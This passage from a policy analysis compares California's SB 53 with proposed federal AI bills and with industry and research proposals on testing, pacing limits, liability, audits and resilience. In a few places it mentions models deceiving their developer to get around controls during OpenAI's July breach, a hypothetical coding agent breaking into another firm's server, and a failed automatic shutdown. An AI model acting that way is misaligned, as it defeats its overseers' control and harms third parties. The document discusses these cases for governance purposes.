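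Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but the text of the law supports its criticism. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. The Carnegie report also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI.

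Singer and colleagues largely support SB 53's approach. They disclose in their report that some contributors have since joined organisations the law affects. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

The public has little official data on compliance so far. California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due from January 2027, and it will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into sexualised images that xAI's Grok produced on X, but Help Net Security reports that the investigation falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

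Anthropic's missing filters show how hard it can be to tell whether a company has complied. The filters were still missing from its human feedback platforms more than three months after SB 53 took effect. Whether this broke the law depends on what Anthropic promised for those platforms in its framework, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty. An annual auditor might have found the fault sooner, but only by testing the filters on every platform.

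California law may not have required OpenAI to report its July breach, one of the most serious known failures of control. Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from the breach, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. It would therefore count as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

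The EU Code's five-day rule fits the incident better because it covers cyberattacks without requiring an injury. OpenAI's public disclosure came well within that limit. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a research model that the company never put on the market. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state would probably have to widen its definition of an incident to include break-ins and thefts that have not yet hurt anyone.

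## How technical recommendations compare with policy-oriented approaches

The state laws require companies to keep promises they wrote themselves. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and researchers proposed moving some decisions about what to promise to a regulator, the courts or an agreement among competitors. None of the federal bills had become law by early December.

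### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three main bills on frontier AI would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described an earlier Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws.

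Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to let an independent organisation test a finished advanced model, and to get approval before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress made a mistake when it left social media companies to regulate themselves.

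The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the coding agent broke into another firm's server to finish a task, its developer might have to pay for the damage even though nobody told the agent to do it.

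The SAFE draft is also the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, could make a company commit to limits on how fast it increases its models' capabilities or inputs such as computing power. Suppose CAISI allowed one threefold increase in training compute every six months. The coding company needs five such increases to reach a hundredfold, so the last could start no sooner than two years after the first.

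Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Independent organisations would evaluate models, but models would not have to meet binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the original version, called that version "a visibility bill at heart", with audits, incident reports and an emergency power to intervene.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the most drastic bill. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

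### Proposals from companies and researchers

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also asks governments to set limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as the systems become more capable and independent. A developer would have to give each agent its own identity, an accountable owner and only the permissions its task needs. The most dangerous systems would need a "safety brake" that someone outside the system controls and has tested. Companies that sell large amounts of computing power, as Microsoft does, would have to check their customers' identities.

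Microsoft wants governments to build on existing industry practices. This would save time, but it could make the largest companies' practices the legal standard.

In a post on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI that people could not understand "may also be beyond our control".

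Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer that reached an agreed threshold would have to stop until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough for the next threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. But OpenAI has not specified the threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass the check.

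OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Models that predict better have lower perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

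Perplexity is convenient for deciding when to pause because engineers can track it throughout a training run. But Pachocki concedes, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what a model gains from reasoning step by step. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one were much better at hacking. OpenAI also calculated its published figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

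The post followed months of calls for a slowdown. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, OpenAI made its own call for a slower race, which Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) covered in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors.

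These calls would require quite different things of a developer. The July statement would commit a company to very little until someone had built the tools. A coordinated pause would make a company stop work it might consider safe. Amodei's proposed legislation would make limits on self-improvement binding, while OpenAI's November post does not mention government involvement.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) makes a more modest proposal. The US government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. This alone would not make developers change their training runs. It would give regulators and insurers an official estimate of the possible damage, which they could use to set penalties, premiums or a risk tolerance. It would help less with probability, because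 they cannot infer how likely an attack is from what it would cost.

### One requirement under both approaches

Suppose the coding company has finished the third of its five increases in compute, and the new model finds serious security flaws that its predecessor missed. The company must decide whether it may start the fourth. The table compares technical guidance, such as the Berkeley compute steps, with a hypothetical CAISI rule under the SAFE draft.

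| Point of comparison | Technical guidance | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tolerance | The company | The government |
| How precise the duty is | Test after each threefold increase | As precise as the standard CAISI writes |
| How fast people can revise it | Within days, if the company agrees | After the first 18 months, as fast as CAISI can change its standards |
| Who checks | Staff, and any outsiders the company invites | Government evaluators inside the company |
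| What happens on failure | The company decides whether to stop | Possible penalties, a ban on use or release, and liability for harm |
| Effect on competition | The careful company loses time | Every company under the rule has to do the tests |

The federal column describes the most demanding of the three bills. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release, so it would not determine whether the company could start the fourth step. Microsoft's mandatory testing also comes before release. Tests at that point would have come too late for OpenAI's July incident, which happened while the model was still being evaluated. Even the SAFE draft's tests before internal deployment might have missed it, depending on whether running a model to test it counts as deploying it.

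### Whose tolerance it is

A company earns the revenue from a new model, but strangers could suffer most of the harm if something goes wrong, so the company has a reason to accept more risk than they would. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the group that criticised SB 53, published a coalition letter asking Senate leaders to have government, "not AI companies", set the binding standards. The signatories also want mandatory independent audits, and argue that the public and lawmakers have little insight into what companies' models can do.

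Companies' separate risk tolerances can add up to more risk than society would accept. A regulator could address this by giving each company a share of the acceptable total.

The main argument for letting companies set their own risk tolerances is that they know more than officials do. The coding company's engineers, for example, know far more than an official about whether the flaws their model found are unusual. That knowledge helps them estimate the risk, but it gives them no special authority to decide how much risk hospitals and banks should bear.

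A law does not necessarily reflect how much risk the public will tolerate, because companies also help write laws. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

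In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's spokesperson called the policies sensible and said the company had advocated them since June.

The draft's threshold also shows how a law can define the severity of a harm without specifying how much risk of that harm is acceptable. Suppose the coding model had a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year, but officials and the company could argue for months about whether a 1% chance was "imminent". The draft would limit only a model's release or use, so the government probably could not use it to stop the fourth training step.

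### Precise tests and slow laws

Technical guidance can be specific and takes few resources to produce. Four researchers wrote the 2022 Berkeley guidance, and an engineer can apply its compute rule with a calculator. The Senate draft from September would instead have given AI companies a "duty of care". Under such a duty, the coding company might not learn whether its testing had been careful enough until a court ruled on it after an accident.

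Agencies can turn broad duties into precise ones, but this takes time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. A rule requiring companies to test for "critical" hacking ability before they continue training could be delayed in the same way.

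Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete kept doubling at the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. A test that CAISI designed when the bill passed might be too easy by the time companies had to take it.

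Lawmakers would make this worse if they wrote a particular test into the statute. Suppose Congress had required companies to pause when a model solved 60% of the Cybench puzzles. Once every new model passed that mark, the rule would either stop all of them or, if companies could continue by filing a report, produce many nearly identical reports. Neither would help officials tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one. The SAFE draft avoids this problem by leaving the details to CAISI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying the bill can adapt as the technology changes.

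A company can replace an outdated hacking test in a day, but if its new model is about to fail, it can weaken the test just as quickly by raising the score that stops training. An agency that has to consult the public before changing a standard is slower to do either. For the coding company, a reasonable compromise would be to let engineers change the test questions freely but require outside approval to change that score.

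### Who checks, and what failure costs

A company that tests its own model before the fourth step can start immediately without sharing secrets. But the people who judge the result may want the run to continue, even if several of them can veto it, as at OpenAI.

Outside evaluators can have weak incentives too. Under Anthropic's draft, AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator who expected to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. If each evaluator independently had a 70% chance of rejecting a dangerous model, the model would have a 30% chance of passing with one evaluator. If the company could try three evaluators and choose the most favourable, that chance would rise to about 66% (1 − 0.7³).

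Government evaluators avoid that conflict of interest, but there may not be enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised an earlier proposal that required CAISI to test models before release but gave it no power to block them, and let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The effectiveness of such a requirement is limited by how many evaluations CAISI can complete. If ten developers each reached five points a year that required testing, and every evaluation took one team four weeks, two teams could complete 26 of the 50 evaluations, and companies could go ahead without the other 24.

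Some outside checking may begin before any of the bills becomes law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline will matter less than whether these auditors examine training runs or mainly read documents. An auditor who checks only that the coding company has a signed test report would reward it for producing paperwork.

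A company that follows only technical guidance is free to continue even if its model fails a test. Its staff may object or resign, and customers may leave if they find out. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and a company that broke the rules could face civil penalties.

Liability works differently, because it makes skipping the test more expensive without requiring anyone to inspect it. Suppose the company estimates a 0.1% chance that its model will cause $10 billion in damage, and that a $3 million round of tests would halve that chance. If the company had to pay for all the damage, the tests would save it an expected $5 million. But if it had only $2 billion and would otherwise go bankrupt, they would save it just $1 million, and skipping them would be cheaper. (All these numbers are invented.)

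Compulsory insurance is one answer to this. Gabriel Weil, writing in the same magazine as Carpenter, argues that developers should have to buy liability insurance instead of choosing their own auditors, because an insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money. An insurer might refuse to cover the fourth training step until it had seen the test results. But insurers would also need to estimate the risk of events that have never happened, which Carpenter's exercise could help with, and their policies would probably cap payouts.

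### Losing ground to a careless competitor

If each of the coding company's five rounds of testing takes two weeks, the company will finish ten weeks later than an equally skilled competitor that skips them. At AISI's estimated rate of progress, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete would grow by about 40% in that time. Customers might well choose the competitor's more capable model.

Competitive pressure has shaped companies' policies. Fortune (2025) quotes a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework under which, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Such clauses make some sense for one company, since its restraint achieves less if the dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. But if every company has one, the least careful developer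 can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards.

AI companies sometimes hold back voluntarily despite competition. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September and says this hurt its competitive position. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by six weeks and says no safety incident prompted the delay. But these delays were short, and each company decided when to end its own. They are evidence that a leading company can withstand a delay of a few weeks, but not that it would accept one long enough to lose its lead.

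OpenAI's shared limits would reduce the pressure if every serious competitor joined and kept to them. Siddiqui notes that getting competitors to agree may be hard. A company might also join publicly and keep training in secret, so the others would need a way to check. A law applies even to companies that would rather not join, but only within its jurisdiction. If the SAFE draft became law, all American developers would have to follow its limits, but a foreign developer might not.

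International agreements therefore depend on inspection. Felix Choussat, writing in the same magazine as Carpenter, thinks the United States and China could begin inspections without new technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies. That access might be enough to find out whether the coding company had stopped before its fourth step. It would be less useful for detecting a project that one country had hidden from the auditors.

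### Making society harder to harm

All these proposals try to influence what developers do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that society should also reform its institutions. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so determine the pace of AI's effects. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

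Resilience works against attackers whatever model they use. A hospital that has fixed its software and can restore its records from backups is better protected even against ransomware made with a model whose developer ignored every rule. This is especially useful when anyone can download a capable model. Microsoft also wants governments and companies to use the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to fix vulnerabilities, protect critical infrastructure and improve screening of orders for genetic material.

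However, resilience does not determine whether the coding company should start its fourth training step. If the company delayed for three months after warning software makers about the flaws its model had found, they would have time to repair them, but somebody would still have to decide on the delay. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. People who expect humans to lose control of AI within a few years will put more weight on limiting development, since a hospital's backups would be little help after such a loss.

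### Where each approach needs the other

In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, the Berkeley researchers Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) wrote that their own technical guidance, the general-purpose profile, was "one small part" of what was needed. They also called for better standards, laws that make those standards mandatory, and regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. They pointed to the turmoil in OpenAI's leadership that autumn as a sign that voluntary commitments are fragile when they depend on executives' support.

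When the researchers tried out the profile, they rated how well GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 met each step of the guidance, using only public information. Besides high, medium and low, they needed a fourth rating, "unclear", for steps where the developer had not published enough. Better guidance would not have solved this, but a law requiring developers to disclose the missing facts could have.

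Laws depend on engineering just as much. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

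OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, so a regulator enforcing the act would need drills to test whether a company's shutdown switch works. Engineers would have to work out the time limit for those drills, since five minutes might be safe for a slow agent but too long for one that can copy itself in seconds.

Legislators can also write technical recommendations into law. Barrett and colleagues cited two standards-based bills from 2023 as examples to follow. The EU Code gives legal weight to methods, such as red teaming, that began as voluntary practice. This is a reason to write good guidance before legislators ask for it, because they are likely to borrow whatever exists.

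The two approaches fit together least well on measurement. To limit the pace of AI, officials need a figure they can compare between companies, and perplexity does not yet provide one. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. With data from several developers, CAISI could check claims such as Anthropic's estimate that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. It would still have to choose a measure that a company could not easily improve by changing how it counts.
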